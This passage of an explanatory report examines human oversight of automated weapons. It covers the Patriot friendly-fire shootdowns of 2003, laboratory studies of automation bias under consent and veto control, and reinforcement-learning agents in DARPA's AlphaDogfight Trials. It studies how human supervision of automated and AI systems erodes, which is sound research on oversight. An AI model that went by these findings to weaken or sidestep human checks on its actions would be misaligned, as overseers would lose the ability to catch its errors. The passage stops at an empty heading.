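Both incidents are also known because they went wrong. More than 30 US surface warships took part in the recent fighting around the Red Sea, and their crews approved many shots at real missiles and drones. Nobody can calculate how often human approval fails, or how many mistakes it prevents, without a count of those shots and of the times a crew examined an unknown track and correctly held fire.

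## The Patriot missile system and the friendly-fire losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three airmen on board. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) blames these losses largely on the way the Army used Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s.

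### Two modes and a borrowed algorithm

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station for the crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Software classifies each object the radar tracks by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF query. The possible labels include "ballistic missile" and "anti-radiation missile", a weapon that homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself.

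In *semi-automatic* mode, the Patriot system helps prepare an engagement but does not fire until an operator authorises it. In *automatic* mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

Patriot's automatic mode was closer to all or nothing than that of Aegis, which lets a captain write detailed rules for automatic fire. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's design is that operators could do little to influence an engagement except stop it.

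A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. There was little else to hit there, and its users would accept a very high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Studies that Hawley contributed to before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 suggested that the algorithms were too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

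### The argument from missile speed

Upgrades beginning in 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War Army crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley accepts the reason for the switch, which is that a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and too complex for a person to take part in every step.

An example with round numbers shows how little time a crew has to decide whether to fire. The crew starts tracking a target 90 kilometres away and plans to hit it at 15 kilometres, using an interceptor that averages one kilometre a second. The interceptor must launch 15 seconds before it meets the target. A ballistic missile at 1.5 kilometres a second covers the 75 kilometres in 50 seconds, which leaves 35 seconds between the start of tracking and launch. An aircraft at 250 metres a second takes 300 seconds, which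 leaves 285 seconds. If five ballistic missiles arrive together and the crew deals with them one at a time, it has seven seconds for each.

The case for automatic fire is therefore strongest in a mass attack. Hawley supports near-autonomous operation in such an attack and warns that operators who distrust the machine and intervene too often could be overwhelmed. Iraq launched no such attack in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in 30 days.

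A wrong label can also leave the crew too little time to check it. Once the software has classified a track as a ballistic missile, the crew acts as quickly as a missile would require, even if the object is an aircraft and they could have taken several minutes.

The Army came out of the 1991 war very confident in Patriot. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that wrong classifications in automatic mode caused near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against relying on the mode, but it had no effect. The Army then cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. By 2003, according to the Defense Science Board, the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

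### Three incidents in eleven days

| Aircraft and local date | Engagement mode | Error | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF Tornado, 23 March | Unclear | Patriot software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile | About one minute |
| US Air Force F-16, 24 March | Automatic, by an unofficial account | The pilot took the Patriot battery for an enemy one | Unclear |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2 April | Automatic, with launchers on standby | The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist | Unclear |

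The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait before three in the morning and had just begun its descent. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their system displayed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and the missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet.

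The Ministry of Defence did not identify the engagement mode. It wrote that the crew had about a minute to decide before launching the missile, which suggests that the launch required their consent. Hawley's account of what commanders did next implies that batteries were already in automatic mode. In either case, the crew accepted the system's classification of the target.

The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the friendly aircraft around them. The inquiry board thought that such a picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply.

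IFF failed in both the battery and the aircraft. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. The codes would have helped only if the fault had left the unencrypted mode working, and a complete loss of power would have disabled both modes.

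The board also criticised the classification rules. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, so the criteria were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. Narrower rules might have missed an unexpected weapon, but they would not have delayed the crew. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting was riskier because a real anti-radiation missile would have had the same time to reach the radar.

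*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence because the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The British board did not dispute that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among the causes, along with training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

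The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* says the radar locked on in preparation for firing. The Defense Science Board added only that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy one.

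StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) attributes the lock on the F-16 to the crew having left the radar and launcher on automatic while taking cover from Iraqi mortar fire. Central Command's statement did not include this explanation. If it is true, the crew could not see the F-16 or use its veto, but the account is unofficial and should not be given much weight. The pilot's situation is clearer. Like the crew that had shot down the Tornado, the pilot had to act on a warning of attack or wait to find out whether it was real.

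After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

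The missile was a PAC-3, a new type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys it by direct impact. In Hawley's reconstruction, the seeker was searching for a nonexistent ballistic missile when it detected an F/A-18. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying the aircraft back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

Central Command gave a different explanation. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports Central Command's finding that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft. The disagreement affects which check might have worked. If the radar was following the jet, an IFF reply or a call to the Navy could have identified it. If the track did not correspond to a real object, no query would have been answered, and the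 lack of a reply would have seemed to confirm that the track was a missile. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that the findings took more than 20 months to appear because the head of Central Command had asked for a review.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the director and crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. The standby arrangement was more to blame. Commanders had improvised a form of consent, but it applied to the launchers rather than to a particular shot, so an order that sounded like preparation removed the last barrier to firing. If the system had required the director to approve firing at that one track, the consequence would have been hard to miss.

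### Why supervision is harder than it looks

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's laboratory then studied what had gone wrong, and Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared its crews to oversee it, and had failed to see that supervising an automated weapon is a different job from operating one by hand.

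Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) explained the difference in *The Human Side of Automation*, an updated version of the 1992 paper. They cited research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Designers sometimes ask operators to keep a log to hold their attention, but operators can fill it in without thinking about the entries. Operators also need a mental model of what the machine is doing, which they cannot easily form from the leftover tasks that Bainbridge described.

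The paper used the engineer Jens Rasmussen's classification of behaviour. *Skill-based* behaviour, such as typing a familiar command, needs almost no conscious thought. *Rule-based* behaviour follows a known procedure. *Knowledge-based* behaviour is working out what to do when no procedure fits. Automation takes over most of the skill-based and rule-based work and leaves people the knowledge-based work, such as dealing with a friendly jet that meets every criterion for a missile.

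The Army's training before 2003 did little to prepare crews for such problems. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. The drills mostly taught crews to follow rules, which the machine already did faster. The Army then moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the crew formally has authority over it. American rules had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in his experience officials considered the requirement met if a person was sitting at the console.

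Hawley (2008), in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, called the rate of friendly fire unacceptable, at 18% of engagements. That is two out of 11, so one more mistake would have made it 25%, and one fewer 10%. Using the Defense Science Board's count of 41,000 flights, the same two shootdowns amount to about one friendly aircraft in every 20,000 sorties. Because friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, as harmless tracks did in the earlier radar example, even an error rate per flight that seems very low can make a large share of missile labels wrong. If the software had mislabelled one flight in 10,000, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its missile labels would have been wrong.

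Even well-trained crews would have needed independent information to catch such errors, and they had little of it. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also found that air defence systems shared far less information than planners assumed, and wrote that a battery could be "very much alone".

### Proposed remedies

Hawley wanted crews to build trust through experience and learn which situations the system handled well and which needed closer scrutiny. He thought training should confront them with difficult cases instead of rushing them towards certification. The 2005 paper also proposed spreading training over a career, with periods of practical work in between. Operators would first learn to monitor the machine and intervene, then to draw lessons from events and adjust its instructions, and finally to plan.

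Hawley's models for the wider organisation were air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, where staff remain wary even after long periods without trouble. He admitted that such wariness is hard to keep up. He was also no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision, so training, his main remedy, has no clear standard.

Hawley also wanted developers to try out prototypes with skilled operators while they could still alter the design. The Pentagon usually fixes a system's requirements at the start and leaves most serious evaluation until development is nearly complete, when changes are expensive. *Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot losses and the Vincennes as two of its four cases, focuses its explanation on flaws in procurement and software development. The Tornado case supports that emphasis. Better training might have made the crew more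 doubtful, but the criteria were too broad long before the crew had its one minute to decide. The F/A-18 case fits Hawley's account better, because a director who fully understood the automatic mode would probably have given a different order.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over major system actions, with new software, displays and training to support this. It also wanted the armed forces to fix identification friend or foe (IFF) and set up safe return corridors for aircraft.

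Hawley's analysis draws on an official assessment and decades of experience, not on a controlled comparison of crews. He also had a stake in it because he had warned the Army in a paper 11 years earlier, although an investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley made the more modest claim that specialists can predict well what kinds of errors people will make with automation, but not when or how often.

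### The missiles Patriot stopped

Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. A single hit on a crowded camp could have killed far more people than the three airmen killed by friendly fire.

Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information was less impressed with Patriot. She argued, according to *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), that Iraq's ballistic missiles were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot could not cope with low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board partly agreed about the ballistic missiles' speed, and noted that they did not break up in flight as Scuds had. But it thought they were still fairly demanding targets because of their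 short range and the wish to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical warheads.

The nine intercepts are good evidence that the system worked against the missiles it faced. They are weaker evidence that automatic mode was worth its two mistakes, because a crew that had to approve each shot might still have stopped some of the nine missiles. The Board's public summary does not estimate how many.

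After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved the shot. Hawley considered this unworkable against ballistic missiles, because there is often too little time to ask for approval, and wrote that it effectively removed Patriot from combat. The policy did no harm in that war because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, but the delay could have led to deaths against an enemy that still had missiles to fire.

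An intermediate policy would keep automatic fire for ballistic missiles but require consent for anti-radiation missiles, which are easier to confuse with aircraft. This might have saved the Tornado if the Patriot crew had also had a working link to headquarters. It would not have saved the F/A-18, because the system classified the false track as a ballistic missile.

### What changed after 2003

The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that all crews test their aircraft's IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits display a warning for every kind of IFF failure. These steps would have given the Tornado's crew a chance to learn of the fault and follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

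By Hawley's account in 2017, the US Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight to engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators to query the system about why it had classified a track as it had. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots. But the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and operators still left their posts before becoming fully proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 kept happening in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had never practised.

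## Controlled experiments on targeting and identification aids

Psychologists and engineers have run controlled experiments on targeting aids for more than three decades, mostly with small groups at computer screens. A researcher can show the same aircraft and the same faulty advice to people working under different arrangements of authority, and knows the right answer in every case. Accidents cannot be compared this way because each happened under only one arrangement. Nobody can rerun the night of 2 April 2003, for example, to find out whether the F/A-18 would have survived if someone had needed to approve the shot.

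### Showing the evidence or recommending the action

In *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990), participants in a simulated air-defence task identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. An aid gave some participants only its estimate of the aircraft's identity (status), others only a recommended action, and others both. When the aid was accurate, the type of information made little difference. When it was wrong, participants who saw only the status made better decisions than those who received a recommendation.

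A likely reason is that a status display leaves the operator one more step, during which they may notice a conflict. But a status label can also mislead. The symbol that led a Patriot crew to shoot down the Tornado only labeled it a missile, but under time pressure the label had almost the same effect as an order to fire.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, varied the kind of aid and how often it was right. Eighteen participants matched friendly artillery units to enemy targets under time pressure. An information aid showed the relevant data for each possible pairing. Of the three decision aids, one ranked all the pairings, one offered a shortlist and one recommended a single pairing. The aids were right in either 60% or 80% of trials.

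Reliable aids made people faster. At 80% reliability, a wrong answer from any of the three decision aids reduced accuracy more than an error by the information aid did. At 60%, errors by both kinds of aid reduced accuracy. The gap appeared with the more reliable aids, probably because participants had less reason to check a recommendation that was usually right. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) likewise found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

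*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) reports that professional controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, but that their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect.

Not every study finds that recommendations are more dangerous than other kinds of help. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids that took over different amounts of a supervisory task, and found automation bias with all three. With the most automated aid, people also did worse when they had to go back to working by hand. Some participants who followed wrong advice had failed to check it, but others had looked at the contradictory evidence and either discounted it or not taken it in. Displaying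 the raw data therefore does not guarantee that people will use them.

### When a recommendation is worth its errors

The trade-off in the artillery experiment is simple to write down. If the aid is right in a share *r* of cases, then:

accuracy = r × (accuracy when the aid is right) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

The following invented numbers illustrate the pattern that Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found at the higher reliability. People with an information aid choose correctly 88% of the time when its data are right and 75% when the data are wrong. People given a recommendation choose correctly 96% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong.

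| Share of cases in which the aid is right | Accuracy with information | Accuracy with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 78% |
| 76% | 85% | 85% |
| 90% | 87% | 91% |
| 97% | 88% | 95% |

The recommendation improves average accuracy if it is right more than about three-quarters of the time, but the average counts all mistakes equally. A wrong recommendation might lead to an attack on a friendly unit, which is far worse than the inefficient pairing of gun and target that a correct one might prevent. If the mistakes that wrong recommendations cause are ten times as harmful as those that correct ones prevent, the recommendation must be right more than about 97% of the time to do more good than harm.

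The break-even point rises if people check less as the aid improves. If their accuracy under wrong advice drops from 50% to 30%, it rises to about 98%. Making an aid more reliable may therefore improve results less than the test figures suggest.

### Consent and veto with several drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared consent and veto directly in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve participants searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones, under manual control, consent and veto. Half had an aid that was always right and half had one that was right 95% of the time, but they were not told which.

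Consent produced better performance than either manual control or veto. It kept operators involved in each decision without making them do all the work by hand. However, Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a later study by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference.

Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment with 12 participants, who were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel. Each supervised four armed drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the operator kept them to a schedule of attacks that changed as new threats and orders came in. Every participant completed one session with seven unexpected events and one with 13, using the same one of four software versions in both.

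| Version | What the software did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule as text | Operator |
| Passive | Displayed the schedule as a coloured timeline | Operator |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods ahead and recommended changes | Operator |
| Super-active | Displayed the timeline and carried out the attacks | Software, unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

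All four groups coped with the lighter session. In the heavier one, the group with the active version scored significantly worse than the others, even though it had more help than the manual and passive groups. These operators kept asking headquarters to postpone attacks to relieve the busy periods the software predicted, and the requests themselves became a burden. The software shaded a likely problem five minutes away the same way as a doubtful one fifteen minutes away, and operators under pressure treated both as equally certain.

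Cummings and Mitchell present this as a conflict with Ruff's first study because they equate their active version with consent. The comparison is loose, since the active software gave advice about scheduling and the operator still armed and fired every weapon by hand. Its poor result is a reason to be wary of advice that draws attention away from the present and toward the future, but it has little bearing on whether people should approve each shot.

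The evidence on veto comes from cancelled targets. Headquarters occasionally announced in a chat window that a target was no longer on the list. An operator who missed the message, or did not connect it with the drone on its way there, would attack the cancelled target. Participants did this seven times in the heavier sessions and once in the lighter ones. Each participant nominally had three chances to make this error in the heavier sessions and two in the lighter ones, so the error rates were about one in five and one in 24.

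Operators with the veto version had the most free time and gave the best answers to questions about the current situation, but they hit more cancelled targets than the passive and active groups. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to automation bias, and suggest that veto may be unsuitable where a mistaken weapons release would have severe consequences. Their caution is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Each version had only three users, and the differences in wrong targets were not statistically significant. The manual group also hit more wrong targets than the passive and active groups, and excessive trust in automatic firing cannot explain their errors because they fired every weapon themselves.

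The experiment also recorded how operators behaved when overloaded. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, missed six targets and left a drone circling for nearly five minutes before noticing that it had stopped following its plan. The operator who deliberately neglected some drones did better, but this compares only two people and was not a test of the strategy.

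Such delays affect how many vehicles one person can supervise. Simple estimates compare how long a drone can be left alone with how long it takes to give it instructions. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added the time drones spend waiting for attention, much of it because the operator has not noticed that they need it. This lowered estimated capacity by up to 67%. Even under veto control, where the software handles most tasks, time lost to poor situation awareness reduced capacity by 36%, so an operator who could manage ten drones according to the simple estimate could manage only about six.

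### Redirecting missiles in flight

Controllers could send the Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile to a new target after launch, whereas earlier versions followed a fixed course. In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, Cummings (2004) reports simulations in which 42 Navy participants monitored missiles and redirected them when orders or circumstances changed. A table called a decision matrix showed which missiles could reach which targets. Like the TADMUS displays for ship captains, it organised the evidence and left the choice to a person.

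Workload rose and performance fell as scenarios became more complex and the number of missiles increased. More surprisingly, many participants answered every chat message before turning to an urgent retargeting problem, although the instructions repeatedly ranked chat as the least important task. Cummings had included the chat window only to measure spare attention and awareness. Participants who were still replying ten seconds after a retargeting alert had lower overall scores. The correlation was modest (−0.29, or about 8% of the variation in scores) and came from an analysis Cummings had not planned. Rules about consent would not prevent this failure, because a controller with full authority over a missile can still spend the available time answering questions about it.

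*Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions* (Jones and Guerlain, 2004) tested the matrix with 42 university students, who handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles with or without it. The matrix proved useful, but the study did not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. A limit such as "no more than 12 missiles per controller" would therefore rest on weak evidence.

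### Who follows an AI's identification

These experiments had too few participants to show which people are most likely to follow a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this question with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. They had either ten or seven seconds for each, and parts of the picture were hidden.

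After each judgement, most participants received a second opinion and could change their answer. The experimenters attributed the opinion to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They also randomized whether the opinion was correct. On average, participants received no opinion in one round out of nine, and their first answer stood.

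People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. Those least familiar with AI switched on the AI's advice 19% of the time, compared with 29% for those with middling familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People who had got every practice round wrong switched on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. This fits Riley's model, in which self-confident pilots rely less on a machine.

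The large sample makes small effects easy to detect, and most of these effects are small. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points with other factors held constant. All the measured factors together accounted for about 2% of the variation, so a commander could not use a questionnaire about AI to predict which operator would accept a bad identification.

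Switching is also a measure of reliance, not bias, because someone who corrects a mistake on good advice counts the same as someone who abandons a right answer on bad advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated the two. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the picture.

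| Result in easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice, given that it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two rows are shares of all rounds, including those with the other kind of advice. The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI. It is a better measure of the risk from wrong advice, which was about one in twelve for cadets and more than one in six for the public.

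Kahn and colleagues call the second row algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were no more willing than the public to accept good advice. The figure probably overstates aversion in both groups. The analysis includes 516 cadet rounds, close to the 524 expected if it covered every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected correct advice. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the public 52%, so this would have happened more often to cadets, and the matching percentages could hide a real difference between the groups.

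Cadets also responded more to the description of the source. They switched 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-founded trust, which it would be in service if the description were accurate. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a supplier's unsupported assurance could have the same influence.

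The paper cites the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, claiming that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Fogarty's investigation does not support this claim. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civil transponder code, but the track was labeled "unknown, assumed enemy". The crew failed to use correct data, which is different from rejecting a correct recommendation.

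### What people say about military AI

The cadets' opinions were more mixed than their behaviour. They were more likely than the public to call AI exciting and beneficial, but also more likely to worry that it was dangerous. Among the public, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by seven. Being a cadet predicted whether someone followed a wrong recommendation, but beliefs about AI and experience with it did not, so scepticism does not seem to explain why the cadets were better at resisting bad advice.

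Surveys of the armed forces measure only opinions. Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) asked American cadets about AI in future wars, and Lushenko (2025) asked serving officers to choose between hypothetical systems that differed in several features. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work found trust in AI in principle, along with a "conservative understanding" of how forces should use and oversee it. *Exploring the Artificial Intelligence "Trust Paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) found that Americans were sometimes more willing to see AI used than to trust it. The technologies covered included armed drones.

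Such answers help a government predict whether officers will object to a weapon or volunteer to serve with it, but they are poor evidence of what an officer will do at a console. An officer who insists on human oversight in a questionnaire may approve every request on a busy night, and one who dislikes AI may still follow it when tired. Willingness to work beside an AI-enabled weapon also does not show that an officer would notice its mistakes.

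### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some of the best evidence supports showing operators how confident the system is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, tested 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw its confidence in each diagnosis as conditions changed, and this group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a response that was not working. Pilots cannot use an overall reliability figure to tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. The same lack of detail harmed the drone operators who could not distinguish likely bottlenecks from doubtful ones. The benefit depends on the system detecting when its output is uncertain, and Patriot's software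 gave no indication that its identification of the Tornado might be wrong.

Explanations have a weaker record. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that designs worked best when they made people engage with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Grisoni and Howells hoped explanations would earn crews' trust, but a plausible explanation may also lead crews to trust a wrong recommendation.

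Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's may be a useful safeguard, because it gives them a position to defend. Everyone in the two aircraft-identification studies judged first, so those studies cannot show whether the order helped. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which included comparison groups, 199 people chose ingredients for healthier meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Designs that forced people to think, including one that asked for their own answer first, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked those designs least. A combat crew with a missile thirty seconds away might also have no time to make a separate judgement first.

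Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest training could be effective. However, the cadets were not randomly assigned to receive it. The academy had selected them, and they differed from the public in nationality and skill at the task. They also took the survey three years later, after AI chatbots had become common. Horowitz added that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". More direct evidence comes from Manzey and colleagues, who found that experiencing an aid's failures changed people's behaviour more than experiencing its successes. That supports Hawley's recommendation to train crews on cases the machine gets wrong, although an operator who has seen too many failures may start to reject good advice.

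Another approach is to give help only when a person needs it. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had participants identify targets from a drone, direct a ground robot, answer radio messages and watch a map for units that moved. Target-recognition software was off in one set of trials, on throughout in another, and in a third came on only if the participant began to miss changes on the map. Both forms of help improved awareness and reduced workload, but the adaptive form reduced workload more and was better at helping participants notice changes. However, the experiment rewarded attention to the map, not catching the software's errors, and an aid that switches itself on makes the kind of mid-flight change that Hicks and Ross's test pilots disliked.

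### From the screen to the combat centre

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The experiments support this warning, but they are a poor guide to how often this would happen in combat. Most participants were students or members of the public, nobody was in danger, and the most they could lose by making a mistake was a prize. Air Force trials of planning software have since used working battle managers, but the other two weaknesses remain.

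The experimenters also chose how often the aid would fail. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft studies and 20% or 40% of the time in the artillery task. Laboratory studies cannot run long enough for participants to encounter errors as rare as Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. If people check less as an aid becomes more reliable, operators in service may be less prepared for a wrong label than the students were. But operators may also have a radio, a flight schedule and colleagues to help them check, which participants in the aircraft studies did not.

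The aircraft studies also did not measure errors of omission, because they presented every opinion as a prompt to reconsider. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, whereas a Patriot crew might wait most of a day and then have one minute to decide.

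## AI pilots and uncrewed combat aircraft

In most of these experiments, software gave people advice or followed a schedule they could see. Developers have also trained programs, called *agents*, to fly in air combat and decide from moment to moment whether to turn, climb, chase an opponent or break off. Some agents fly a crewed fighter with a pilot on board. Others fly uncrewed jets built to accompany fighters into battle. The US Air Force began firing missiles from these jets in 2026.

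### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a three-day contest in which AI agents flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one dogfights (combat close enough for pilots to see each other), armed only with a gun. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat seven other companies' agents and then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

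Heron and the runner-up both used *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries out actions in a simulator, receives points for good results and adjusts itself to earn more. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the runner-up, which had two layers. Several programs each specialised in one aspect of a fight, and another program chose among them as the fight developed. The runner-up also won 5–0 in matches against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. Luck is unlikely to explain these results, since two separately built agents beat expert pilots without losing a fight.

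An agent's tactics depend heavily on how its developers award the points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can attack head-on or turn to get behind its opponent. Head-on, it wins 70% of fights, loses 20% and collides in 10%. By turning, it wins 60%, loses 20% and draws 20%. If a win earns one point, a loss costs one and anything else counts as zero, the average scores are:

head-on: 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5

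turning: 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

The agent will learn to attack head-on. If the penalty for a collision is ten points, the head-on score falls to −0.5 and the agent will learn to turn. The developers make a tactical choice when they set this penalty, perhaps without thinking of it as one.

The contest gave the software several artificial advantages. The simulator supplied the opponent's exact position and speed, which a real pilot has to judge by eye or get from imperfect sensors. The agents could also fire their guns while flying straight at an opponent, which US pilots are not allowed to do in training because of the risk of collision. The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and could not feel the aircraft move.

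Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that DARPA officials thought AI still had a long way to go before pilots would let it fly in combat. Justin Mock, who commentated on the fights for DARPA, told Verdict that it was wrong to treat the result as definitive, and that fighter pilots "trust what works".

### Dogfights with a real aircraft

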